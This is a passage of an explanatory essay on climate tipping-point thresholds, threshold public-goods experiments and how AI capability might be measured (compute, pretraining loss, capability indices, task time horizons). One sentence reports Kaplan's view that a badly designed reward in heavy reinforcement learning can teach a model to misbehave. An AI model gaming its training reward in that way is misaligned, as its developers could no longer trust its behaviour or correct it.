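Armstrong McKay explains in a guide to the paper that he and his colleagues went through more than 220 papers published since 2008, extracted estimates of thresholds, timescales and impacts, and combined them by judgement. They did not run a survey. The table gives five of their results.

| Element | Best estimate | Range | Confidence in the threshold | Years for the change to unfold |
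|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3°C | High | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1–3°C | High | 2,000 (500–13,000) |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1–2°C | High | 10 |
| North Atlantic subpolar gyre | 1.8°C | 1.1–3.8°C | High | 10 (5–50) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C | 1.4–8°C | Low | 50 (15–300) |

The subpolar gyre is a rotating current south of Greenland, where surface water cools, becomes denser and mixes to great depth. That mixing can fail sooner than the wider Atlantic circulation and independently of it.

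The range for the Atlantic circulation is wide because the models behave differently. The circulation collapsed at 1.4–1.9°C in three runs of one older model and at 2.2–2.5°C in two runs of another, while in other models it only declined gradually. The 2008 estimate was 3.5–5.5°C, so the range widened after fourteen more years of research, which probably means the earlier range was too narrow.

Sebastian Bathiany, a climate researcher who was not involved in the paper, told Carbon Brief that it was more transparent than some earlier work but that its coloured bars were not a "statistical assessment" of the chance of tipping (Tandon, 2022, *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger ‘multiple’ tipping points*). In the same article, Armstrong McKay himself called the work "inevitably subjective". The paper's wording can be misread as giving probabilities, because it calls tipping "possible" above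 the bottom of a range and "likely" above the best estimate, though neither word corresponds to a calculated probability.

### From an uncertain threshold to a smooth curve

Suppose that Greenland has one sharp threshold and that we know only the three numbers in the table. To get probabilities, we have to assume how likely each value in the range is. A simple choice is a triangular distribution, which rises in a straight line from zero at 0.8°C to a peak at 1.5°C and falls in a straight line to zero at 3°C. The chance that the threshold lies below a given warming *T* is the share of the triangle's area to the left of *T*:

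for *T* between 0.8 and 1.5: (*T* − 0.8)² / (2.2 × 0.7)

for *T* between 1.5 and 3: 1 − (3 − *T*)² / (2.2 × 1.5)

Here 2.2 is the width of the whole range, and 0.7 and 1.5 are the widths below and above the peak. At 2°C, for example, the chance is 1 − 1/3.3, or about 70%. The last column of the table shows the chance if every value between 0.8 and 3°C is equally likely instead.

| Warming | Chance of having crossed, triangular | Chance of having crossed, all values equally likely |
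|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C | 10% | 18% |
| 1.5°C | 32% | 32% |
| 2.0°C | 70% | 55% |
| 2.5°C | 92% | 77% |

At the best estimate of 1.5°C, the chance of having crossed the threshold is about one in three. This estimate, the peak of the triangle, is the most probable single value, but the range extends further above it than below, so most of the probability lies at higher temperatures. The chance reaches 66%, the IPCC's usual minimum for "likely", at about 1.9°C.

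The probability rises smoothly, although the threshold in the example is sharp, because the curve describes our knowledge of where the threshold lies. At any given moment the Greenland ice sheet has either crossed it or not, and a 70% chance does not mean that 70% of the ice will be lost. If new research showed that the threshold was between 1.6 and 1.8°C, the chance at 1.5°C would drop from 32% to zero and the chance at 2°C would rise from 70% to 100%, even though the ice sheet itself had not changed.

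A graph of heat deaths against temperature might look much like a graph of the probability that an ice sheet will cross its threshold, but for a different reason. Each extra tenth of a degree of heat does a little more damage to people, so the curve would remain gradual even with better research. This difference matters for decisions about limiting warming. Stopping at 1.9°C instead of 2°C would certainly prevent some heat deaths, but it would either keep the ice sheet from crossing its threshold or have no effect on whether it crosses.

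Iseri, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2018) did a fuller version of this calculation in *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management*. They gave Greenland's threshold a best estimate of 1.6°C and a 95% chance of lying between 1 and 4°C, in a distribution with a long upper tail. They also treated the warming as uncertain, because a policy that aims for 1.5°C may miss its target. The chance of exceeding the threshold by 2100 was 24.8% for a 1.5°C target and 44.5% for a 2°C target. When they made every threshold between 1 and 4°C equally likely, the figures fell to 13.6% and 26.4%. The choice of distribution therefore nearly halved the estimates, and there is little evidence to guide that choice.

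More elaborate studies have the same dependence on their inputs. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, a 2024 paper, uses a simple model of four linked elements: the two ice sheets, the Amazon and the Atlantic circulation. For each temperature path, the model runs with 11,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales and interactions, and the tipping risk is the percentage of runs in which at least one element has tipped. The model usefully separates the crossing of a threshold from the slower tipping that follows, but the percentage still depends on the ranges the researchers chose.

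### Can statistics predict the date of an Atlantic collapse?

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on uncertain thresholds by looking for signs of instability in observations. The main sign is slower recovery from small disturbances near a fold bifurcation. In the equation from the previous section, a small disturbance shrinks by half in 0.35 units of time when λ is 0, 0.8 units when λ is 0.3, and 3.7 units when λ is 0.38, just short of the threshold.

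Slower recovery leaves two traces in a record, which researchers call early-warning signals. Each measurement becomes more like the one before it, because the system has not had time to return to normal. In the equation, the correlation between measurements one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 to 0.42 and then to 0.83. The fluctuations also grow, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have died away.

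Direct records of the Atlantic circulation are too short for this method, so researchers have used sea-surface temperature or salinity in the subpolar gyre instead. Niklas Boers reported early-warning signals in such records in 2021. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used a record of this kind to estimate when the circulation would collapse.

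The date holds only if the surface record represents the whole circulation, the system is approaching a fold bifurcation, and the driver keeps changing in the assumed way. In 2024 Ben-Yami and colleagues replied that the uncertainties were too large to predict tipping times from historical data. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, add that current climate models show no slowing of this kind in historical simulations. They also say the circulation may be prone to tipping through random fluctuations, which would give no such warning.

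Lohmann tested the method in a case where the assumption of a fold bifurcation holds. He ran a simple equation 10,000 times with random noise while the driver rose steadily past the threshold. Taken together, the runs showed clear warning signs just before the system tipped, but long after the driver had crossed the threshold. With only one record, as in the real ocean, a researcher must also estimate and subtract the underlying trend, which removes most of the signal.

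Lohmann also raises the problem of knowing what to measure. In several models, the strength of the Atlantic circulation shows no warning sign before the circulation collapses, while other variables do. Searches of simulated collapses have found about as many places where the fluctuations shrink as places where they grow. Researchers who check enough places will therefore find a warning somewhere. Lohmann would still count early-warning signals as one line of evidence, provided that models and physical theory show in advance which variable should display them.

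These objections are convincing reasons to doubt a predicted date, but they do not show that the circulation is safe, because a method that cannot reliably detect danger also cannot rule it out. Researchers also still disagree about the data. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) reach opposing conclusions.

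### Are the models too stable or too unstable?

For years, researchers complained that climate models made the Atlantic circulation too stable. The IPCC agreed in its Sixth Assessment, and Armstrong McKay and colleagues took this as a reason to think the real circulation is more vulnerable than the simulated one. But when modelling groups extended newer simulations to 2300, the deep part of the circulation shut down in every model under the highest emissions, and in at least one model under every emissions scenario.

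In the sequence Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks describe, warmer air stops the surface water from becoming dense enough to sink, and deep mixing in the far North Atlantic collapses within 20 to 30 years. The supply of dense water to the deep ocean then runs out, and the deep circulation fades over the next 50 to 100 years. A shallow remnant survives but carries no heat to the far north, so the effect on Europe is the same as that of a complete collapse.

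Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks give two reasons to ask whether the circulation now collapses too easily in models. The first is that some models warm too much in response to greenhouse gases and react too strongly to changes in air pollution. The second is that measurements show no clear decline. Instruments across the Atlantic at 26°N have found only a weak downward trend since 2004, and the Florida Current, which is part of the circulation, has been broadly stable for four decades. But detecting a trend caused by climate change probably takes 30 to 70 years of data, and there are worrying signs elsewhere, such as temporary shutdowns of deep mixing in the Labrador Sea between 2021 and 2023. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks do not claim that the models are probably too unstable. They want researchers to check each link in the sequence against observations and finer-scaled models.

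Another argument for expecting a collapse, that most models leave out meltwater from Greenland which should make one more likely, has weakened somewhat. According to Pare (2026), in *Greenland meltwater will drive a 'strong weakening, but not a shutdown'*, new simulations suggest that meltwater will slow the circulation considerably but probably won't shut it down for good. That fits the finding, which Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks cite, that changes in heat over the sinking regions are at least ten times as important as changes in fresh water.

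SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean* (2026), a text from Utrecht University, reports that the circulation's survival could also depend on how fast the Earth warms, a effect known as rate-induced tipping. If so, the range of 1.4–8°C partly reflects differences in the speed of warming, and more research on the temperature threshold could not remove that part of the range.

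### Coral reefs

Warm-water coral reefs respond to warming within about a decade, so their threshold is the easiest to check. The 2022 estimates put the lower end of the range for that threshold at 1°C of warming, which the world has already passed. Reefs are one of four case studies in *The Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025), alongside the Amazon, the Atlantic circulation and mountain glaciers. More than 160 researchers contributed to the report.

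A single temperature threshold probably can't describe all reefs. Corals bleach when the water around them becomes too hot and they expel the algae they live on, so every reef has its own limit. Armstrong McKay and colleagues count reefs as a tipping element only because a single hot spell can bleach corals along about 1,000 km of coast at once. They also note that corals may be able to adapt if warming is slow enough, and that overfishing, sediment and more acidic water also damage reefs. A well-protected reef might therefore survive a temperature that kills a polluted one. The IPCC expects reefs to disappear almost completely by 2°C of warming, but these differences suggest that the loss will be more like a series of local collapses than a single global event.

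### Storylines for outcomes of unknown likelihood

Where the evidence allows, the IPCC assigns a likelihood to an outcome. In 2019 it called a collapse of the Atlantic circulation this century "very unlikely, but physically plausible". Armstrong McKay and colleagues read the Sixth Assessment as raising that likelihood to "unlikely". For some outcomes, experts do not know the probability or cannot agree on one, which is called deep uncertainty. The IPCC then sometimes uses a storyline, a physically consistent account of how events could unfold, without a probability.

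The Sixth Assessment's main example is a sea-level storyline in which Antarctica's floating ice shelves break up earlier than expected, the ice behind them retreats unstoppably, tall ice cliffs collapse into the sea, and Greenland melts faster than projected. With very high emissions, the sea could then rise by nearly 2 metres by 2100. Scientists dispute how much the collapse of ice cliffs matters, so the IPCC did not assign a probability to this outcome and said only that it could not rule it out.

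An engineer designing a flood barrier can use such a storyline to ask whether the barrier would hold or could be raised later. The storyline is much less useful for deciding how much to spend, since that depends on how likely the outcome is. A detailed account can also seem more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable.

The Seventh Assessment should treat these outcomes more systematically. The outline that governments agreed in 2025 gives the physical science volume a chapter on abrupt changes, critical thresholds and tipping points, topics that the Sixth Assessment spread over several chapters. The chapter's title also includes "low-likelihood" events, the term that Kopp and his co-authors wanted to replace.

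## Experiments on how people respond to thresholds

Published estimates of a single climate threshold often span a degree or more. Economists have used laboratory games to test whether this kind of uncertainty changes what people do. Other researchers have used surveys to test whether hearing about tipping points changes how people respond to climate change.

### A game with poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €11 and could buy up to 20 poker chips for a shared pot, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Each student also received a separate €20 so that nobody would lose money overall.

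The cheap chips stood for ordinary cuts in emissions, the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air, and the €15 for the damage from crossing a climate threshold. The players' instructions did not mention climate change. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

When the players knew the group needed 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one player in each bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. In a second version, the players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups avoided the loss.

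The results were very different when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Proposals averaged 166 chips and pledges totalled about 158, but groups bought only 77 on average. Making the size of the loss uncertain as well changed little. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had a chance of 20% or less, and all of them fell short of the threshold that a computerised spinning wheel picked at the end.

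### Why a known threshold can hold a group together

An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and pays back €0.05, so the net cost is €0.95. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players buy 15 each, a tenth player who also buys 15 finishes with €12.50. Buying one fewer expensive chip would save that player €0.95 but lose them €15, because the group would fall short. An agreement to buy 15 chips each is therefore self-enforcing, since no player gains by breaking it.

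Buying nothing is also a stable outcome, because one player's 20 chips are useless if nobody else buys any. The players therefore have to coordinate on the better outcome, and their proposals and pledges help them do so.

With an uncertain threshold, one more chip only lowers the probability of the loss. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, each chip bought within that range lowers the probability by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the buyer. An expensive chip is worth buying only if

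15 / *R* ≥ 0.95, or *R* ≤ 15.8

For the range of 100 to 200, the chip saves its buyer an expected €0.15 and costs €0.95. Buying it is still worthwhile for the group, whose ten members together gain €1.50 from the lower risk and €0.50 in payments. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma because everyone would be better off if all contributed, but each player gains by not contributing.

A threshold range of 140 to 160 chips is already wide enough to give each player a reason to buy too few. If all ten players buy 16 chips, the group is safe and each player finishes with €12. A player who buys only the ten cheap chips can expect €13.20 as long as the others still buy 16. But if all ten do this, the group has only 100 chips, the loss is certain, and each player is left with only the separate €20.

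### Narrowing the range

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by running three more versions with 300 new students. The table compares these with two earlier ones. A group had to reach the top of its range to be completely safe.

| Threshold (chips) | Expected saving to the buyer from one more chip | Average bought by a group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
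|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 for the chip that completes the total | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, the six groups that fell short of complete safety still had a 30–80% chance of avoiding the loss. Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, which is consistent with the predicted collapse point of 15.8. Groups contributed 36 fewer chips with the 140–160 range than with the 145–155 range, although full safety required only five more.

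The theory was less accurate about how far cooperation would fall. It predicted that players facing the three wider ranges would buy nothing, but many bought the ten cheap chips, and some bought more.

The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, the line would move to 31.6 chips, and cooperation could in theory continue under the 140–160 and 135–165 ranges. The precision scientists must reach before a threshold becomes useful therefore depends on how bad the loss would be compared with the cost of avoiding it.

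Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that governments cannot rely on fear of an uncertain threshold and should build penalties or incentives into their treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. The MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships set technical standards for oil tankers that became more worthwhile for each country to adopt as others did so.

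Competing AI developers might face the same incentives if some level of capability would endanger all of them and nobody knew what that level was. An AI ember with a wide risk transition could help them negotiate a limit, but these results suggest that it would not be enough to make them keep to the limit without outside enforcement.

### Repeated games and early warnings

The Magdeburg students made one decision, whereas governments negotiate repeatedly and can see what others have done. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, describes a longer game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Each member of a six-person group started with $40 and gave $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left.

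Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What the group knew | Average total given | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

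The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of success rose from 42% to 61%, but with only ten groups in each version, this increase was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups that received the warning gave the $132 ($22 per player) that would have guaranteed success. Most of the others aimed for about $120, which left them with an even chance of disaster.

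Uncertainty did less harm here than in Magdeburg, and Hurlstone and colleagues link this to the repeated rounds. Part of the difference comes from the ranges. When a range starts at $0, every dollar improves the group's chances, so giving $101 brings a 42% chance of success. In Magdeburg's widest range, the first 100 chips did not improve the group's chances.

The two experiments also gave different results on how narrow a range must be. The Australian range of $108–132 and the Magdeburg range of 135–165 chips each have a width equal to 20% of their midpoint. No Magdeburg group with that range had any chance of success, while the Australian groups had a 61% chance on average. This difference is a good reason not to apply a percentage from either game to climate negotiations, though it is not a failed replication, because the games had different costs and losses.

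Players in both experiments knew the odds. Climate thresholds are harder because experts disagree about the probabilities. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier research had modelled an uncertain threshold as a known risk. The working paper *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that uncertainty did the most damage when players knew neither the threshold nor its probabilities. Groups did better if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

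An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

### From students to governments

The students who played these games risked roughly the price of a meal. Governments have far more to lose from climate change, which might make them more cautious, but cutting emissions also costs them far more. A student who contributes also benefits within the hour, whereas a government pays now for benefits that may come decades later and mostly to people in other countries.

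The players within each group were also identical, unlike countries. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a 2011 game by Tavoni and others in which, for the first three rounds, the software made three poor players give the maximum and three rich players give nothing. Once the players could choose freely, the rich still gave much less, and groups succeeded more often if their members could make pledges.

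Barrett and Dannenberg see a parallel with the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, in which governments endorsed a limit of 2°C but pledged cuts too small to meet it. The two cases are similar, but the pledges could have fallen short for other reasons, such as the cost of the cuts or opposition at home. The games are evidence that uncertainty can weaken cooperation, but much weaker evidence that it was the main obstacle at Copenhagen.

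### Telling people about tipping points

Public support makes it easier for governments to set emissions limits. Bellamy (2023), in *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,773 people in Britain. About a quarter had heard of none of the ten tipping points he listed. Most knew about the loss of Arctic sea ice, but only 20% had heard of a slowdown of the Atlantic circulation.

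Respondents were more pessimistic about tipping points than about climate change in general. While 28.8% expected humanity to respond effectively to climate change, only 20.0% expected the same for tipping points. But the share expecting an ineffective response rose by only 3 percentage points, from 46.1% to 49.2%, while "don't know" answers rose by 5 points, so the difference is weaker evidence of despair than it seems. Most respondents also supported all six responses that Bellamy asked about, from energy efficiency (83%) to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth (56%).

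Everyone in the survey read about tipping points, so the survey cannot show whether the information changed anyone's views. Testing that requires assigning people to different messages at random. Kopp and colleagues, in their criticism of the term "tipping point", cite a 2020 online experiment in Germany that did this with 381 people. One group read that warming would be steady and saw a straight line rising. Another read that the climate would pass tipping points and saw a line that curved upwards. A third read only a general warning, and a fourth read nothing.

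People who read about tipping points rated abrupt changes as more likely than did people who saw the straight line (5.6 versus 4.8 on a seven-point scale). But they did not consider climate change riskier, more catastrophic or harder to control, and they were no less confident that people could do something about it.

The participants could also promise part of a possible €50 prize to an environmental group. Those who saw either graph promised about €7 more on average than those who read nothing, and the shape of the line made no difference. The participants were already very worried about climate change, so their concern had little room to rise. The message was also abstract. It named no ice sheet or ocean current, and the curve showed no threshold.

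Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Missing the (tipping) point*, used longer texts in a survey of 851 adults in Norway. Beforehand, only 13% could give a correct example or feature of a climate tipping point. Half the texts explained tipping points, including abrupt change and domino effects, and the other half described climate change in general. The tipping-point texts raised concern only very slightly more than the general ones.

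The UK's Met Office has since studied how people understand the words themselves. *An Up-HILL Battle* (Macneill, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes focus groups with 29 of its staff, who often relied on everyday meanings that differed from the scientific ones. Climate policy officials in government also found the terms confusing. Scientists add to the problem by leaving terms undefined. The physical science volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment uses "collapse" 79 times without defining it.

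Macneill and colleagues write that there is no evidence that talking about tipping points makes people see climate change as riskier, feel more able to act, or take action. The claim about risk is slightly too strong, given the small effect in Norway. The claim about action is fair, since the German experiment measured donations and found no advantage for the tipping-point message.

### Fear, action and the 1.5°C limit

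Kopp and colleagues argue that fear attracts attention but is a poor way to get people to act. They say people respond more readily to dangers that seem certain and close, and that governments often change policy after a visible disaster. Robert Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing. New York City, by contrast, invested heavily in climate adaptation after Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

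Kopp and colleagues also worry about "doomism", the belief that catastrophe is now inevitable and action is pointless. The evidence for this part of their argument is thin. They present the link to doomism as a hypothesis for others to test, and the German experiment found no loss of confidence among people who read about tipping points.

Kopp and his co-authors have a stronger objection to treating policy targets as physical thresholds. Governments chose 1.5°C and 2°C after considering many kinds of harm. Someone who believes catastrophe begins at exactly 1.5°C may see little reason to cut emissions once the world has passed it. *Scientists Question the Use of “Tipping Point” Metaphor in Climate Change Discussions* (Golugula, 2024) quotes Elisabeth Gilmore, one of the co-authors, as saying "1.45°C is bad, and 1.55°C is worse." The same mistake could lead a government to take drastic measures,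 such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, merely to hold warming at 1.49°C.

The laboratory games show why a sharp limit is still appealing. If every government believed that disaster lay just beyond 2°C, each would have a strong reason to keep its promises. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that this is why negotiators wanted scientists to supply the number, because a threshold picked by politicians would not be credible. The Copenhagen Accord called 2°C the "scientific view". Within a year, governments were discussing 1.5°C instead, which suggests they did not believe that nature had fixed the limit at 2°C.

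Timothy Lenton and other tipping-point researchers have a different worry, that smooth projections could give society a false sense of security. Nadeau and colleagues recall that Lenton and his co-authors gave this warning in 2008. Lenton has also defended the phrase "tipping point" as an aid to understanding, and he told Grist that he was sad to see climate scientists arguing with each other instead of working together against a well-organised opposition.

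The experiments partly support both sides. The German participants learned that the climate might change abruptly, as Lenton would expect, but this did not make them more willing to donate, which is what Kopp would expect. A message can therefore be worth sending because it is accurate, even if it does not prompt people to act.

### Testing the ember diagram

None of these experiments used a burning-ember diagram, so they don't show whether readers understand one. Researchers could show one group an ember diagram and another group the same temperatures in a table, then ask both groups whether white means safe, whether something sudden happens where the bar turns red, and whether a long blur means that the experts were unsure or that the risk rises slowly.

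A good test would include a version that also shows the experts' confidence, because the colours alone cannot answer the third question. The researchers could also ask readers where they would set a limit on warming. If people who saw the ember were more likely to choose the exact point where red begins, the colours would be encouraging them to confuse a judgement of risk with a physical threshold, as people do with 1.5°C.

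## Whether AI capability can play the part of temperature

Most burning embers have global mean temperature on their axis, for four good reasons. It is a single, measurable physical quantity, and a degree means the same now as it did in 1990. Everyone lives under the same global mean, though some places warm faster than others. Warming causes many kinds of harm, from dying reefs to failed harvests. Governments can also influence it, because warming grows roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. Temperature leaves out the speed of warming and people's ability to adapt, but researchers can still plot all five reasons for concern against it.

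No measure of AI capability meets all four conditions. The amount of computing used in training is the easiest for governments to limit, but it doesn't predict well what a model can do. Tests of a dangerous skill such as hacking are much more closely related to harm, but each covers only one risk.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A common estimate for language models is

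operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion operations, or just under 10²⁶. Later stages of training add to the total.

A developer can work out how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and inspectors could check that number against the company's chips and electricity use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models.

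In the climate comparison, though, compute corresponds to emissions, not temperature. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming regardless of who emits it or when, but the capability gained from each computing operation is not fixed, because better algorithms get more from the same compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run.

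There were earlier signs of this. In Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5, a very large model, to be worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based on 10²⁶ operations alone had already missed an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been proposing a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026 and expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'. A lower threshold would cover more models for now, but if algorithms keep improving, developers will eventually reach the same capability with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

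This is a problem for treaties that would rely on counting chips. LessWrong user backslashN pointed out (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) that some proposals let algorithms spread freely because inspectors would watch every computing cluster big enough to use them. If 10²⁶ operations are enough for a frontier model, inspectors would need to watch many more clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that a claim about "most" Claude models leaves room for the largest ones to have used more. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies also need it to run experiments and produce training data. A company's total compute may therefore be a better measure of its progress than the size of any single run.

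### Pretraining loss

A measure one step closer to capability comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each token, the model gives a probability *p* to the one that actually comes next. The loss is

loss = −(average of ln *p*)

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

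In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Companies would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The proposal is the closest thing in AI to a temperature target. Loss has the advantage that developers can measure it before the later training that may make a model dangerous.

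That later training is also the main problem, because loss does not measure the improvement it brings. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. The table compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, using figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's article.

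| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

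The relationship between pretraining loss and capability indices also changes over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Capability indices did not speed up to match.

Kaplan identifies two drawbacks of using loss as a limit, besides its failure to capture the effect of reinforcement learning. First, a company could easily worsen its loss on purpose, for example by changing how training winds down, without making the finished product any worse. Customers do not pay for low loss. Governments have no equivalent way around a climate target, since reporting a different number does not cool the planet. Second, OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, so its figures are not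 comparable with Anthropic's.

A limit on loss could also push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers that riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave, and intense training makes the misbehaviour worse.

### A composite index

A capability index combines many tests because models eventually reach the top of any single one. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

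The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, covers 41 benchmarks. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose an old model and an intermediate one have scores on benchmark A, while the intermediate one and a new one have scores on benchmark B. The intermediate model's scores link the two benchmarks, so the index can compare the old model with the new one.

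The index's scale is arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at a medium setting, 150. Celsius was similarly set by the freezing and boiling points of water, but a degree also corresponds to a physical amount of heat, while an index point doesn't correspond to anything outside the tests.

A ten-point gain in capability can therefore raise scores by very different amounts. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steep slope (*a* = 0.2), the expected score rises from 50% at 150 points to 88% at 160 and 98% at 170. On another with the same difficulty but a shallow slope (*a* = 0.05), it rises from 50% to 62% to 73% over the same range. A harm that depends on the first kind of skill could appear within a few points, while one that depends on the second would grow slowly. The experts drawing the embers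 would have to find out which kind of skill each risk depends on.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gaps this small may mean little. For an earlier model, o3, Epoch AI gives a score of 147.1, with a 90% confidence range of 145.3 to 148.5. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range spans nearly three months of progress.

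Anthropic's internal index, shown in the table above, adapts Epoch's by adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. The reference page *Epoch AI* warns against comparing the two directly. Fable 5.1 scores 164 on one and 174.6 on the other. Anyone drawing an ember chart would have to specify the index as carefully as climate scientists specify a temperature baseline. Unlike temperatures measured from different baselines, scores on the two indices can't be converted by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

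### The length of task a system can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses hours of human work, which are easier to picture than index points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI system attempts the same tasks. METR then fits a curve for the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*:

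chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the system should succeed half the time, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 16 hours and *k* at 1, the system would succeed at 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that the system works unattended for 16 hours, or that it has an even chance of completing every task of that length. The system is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

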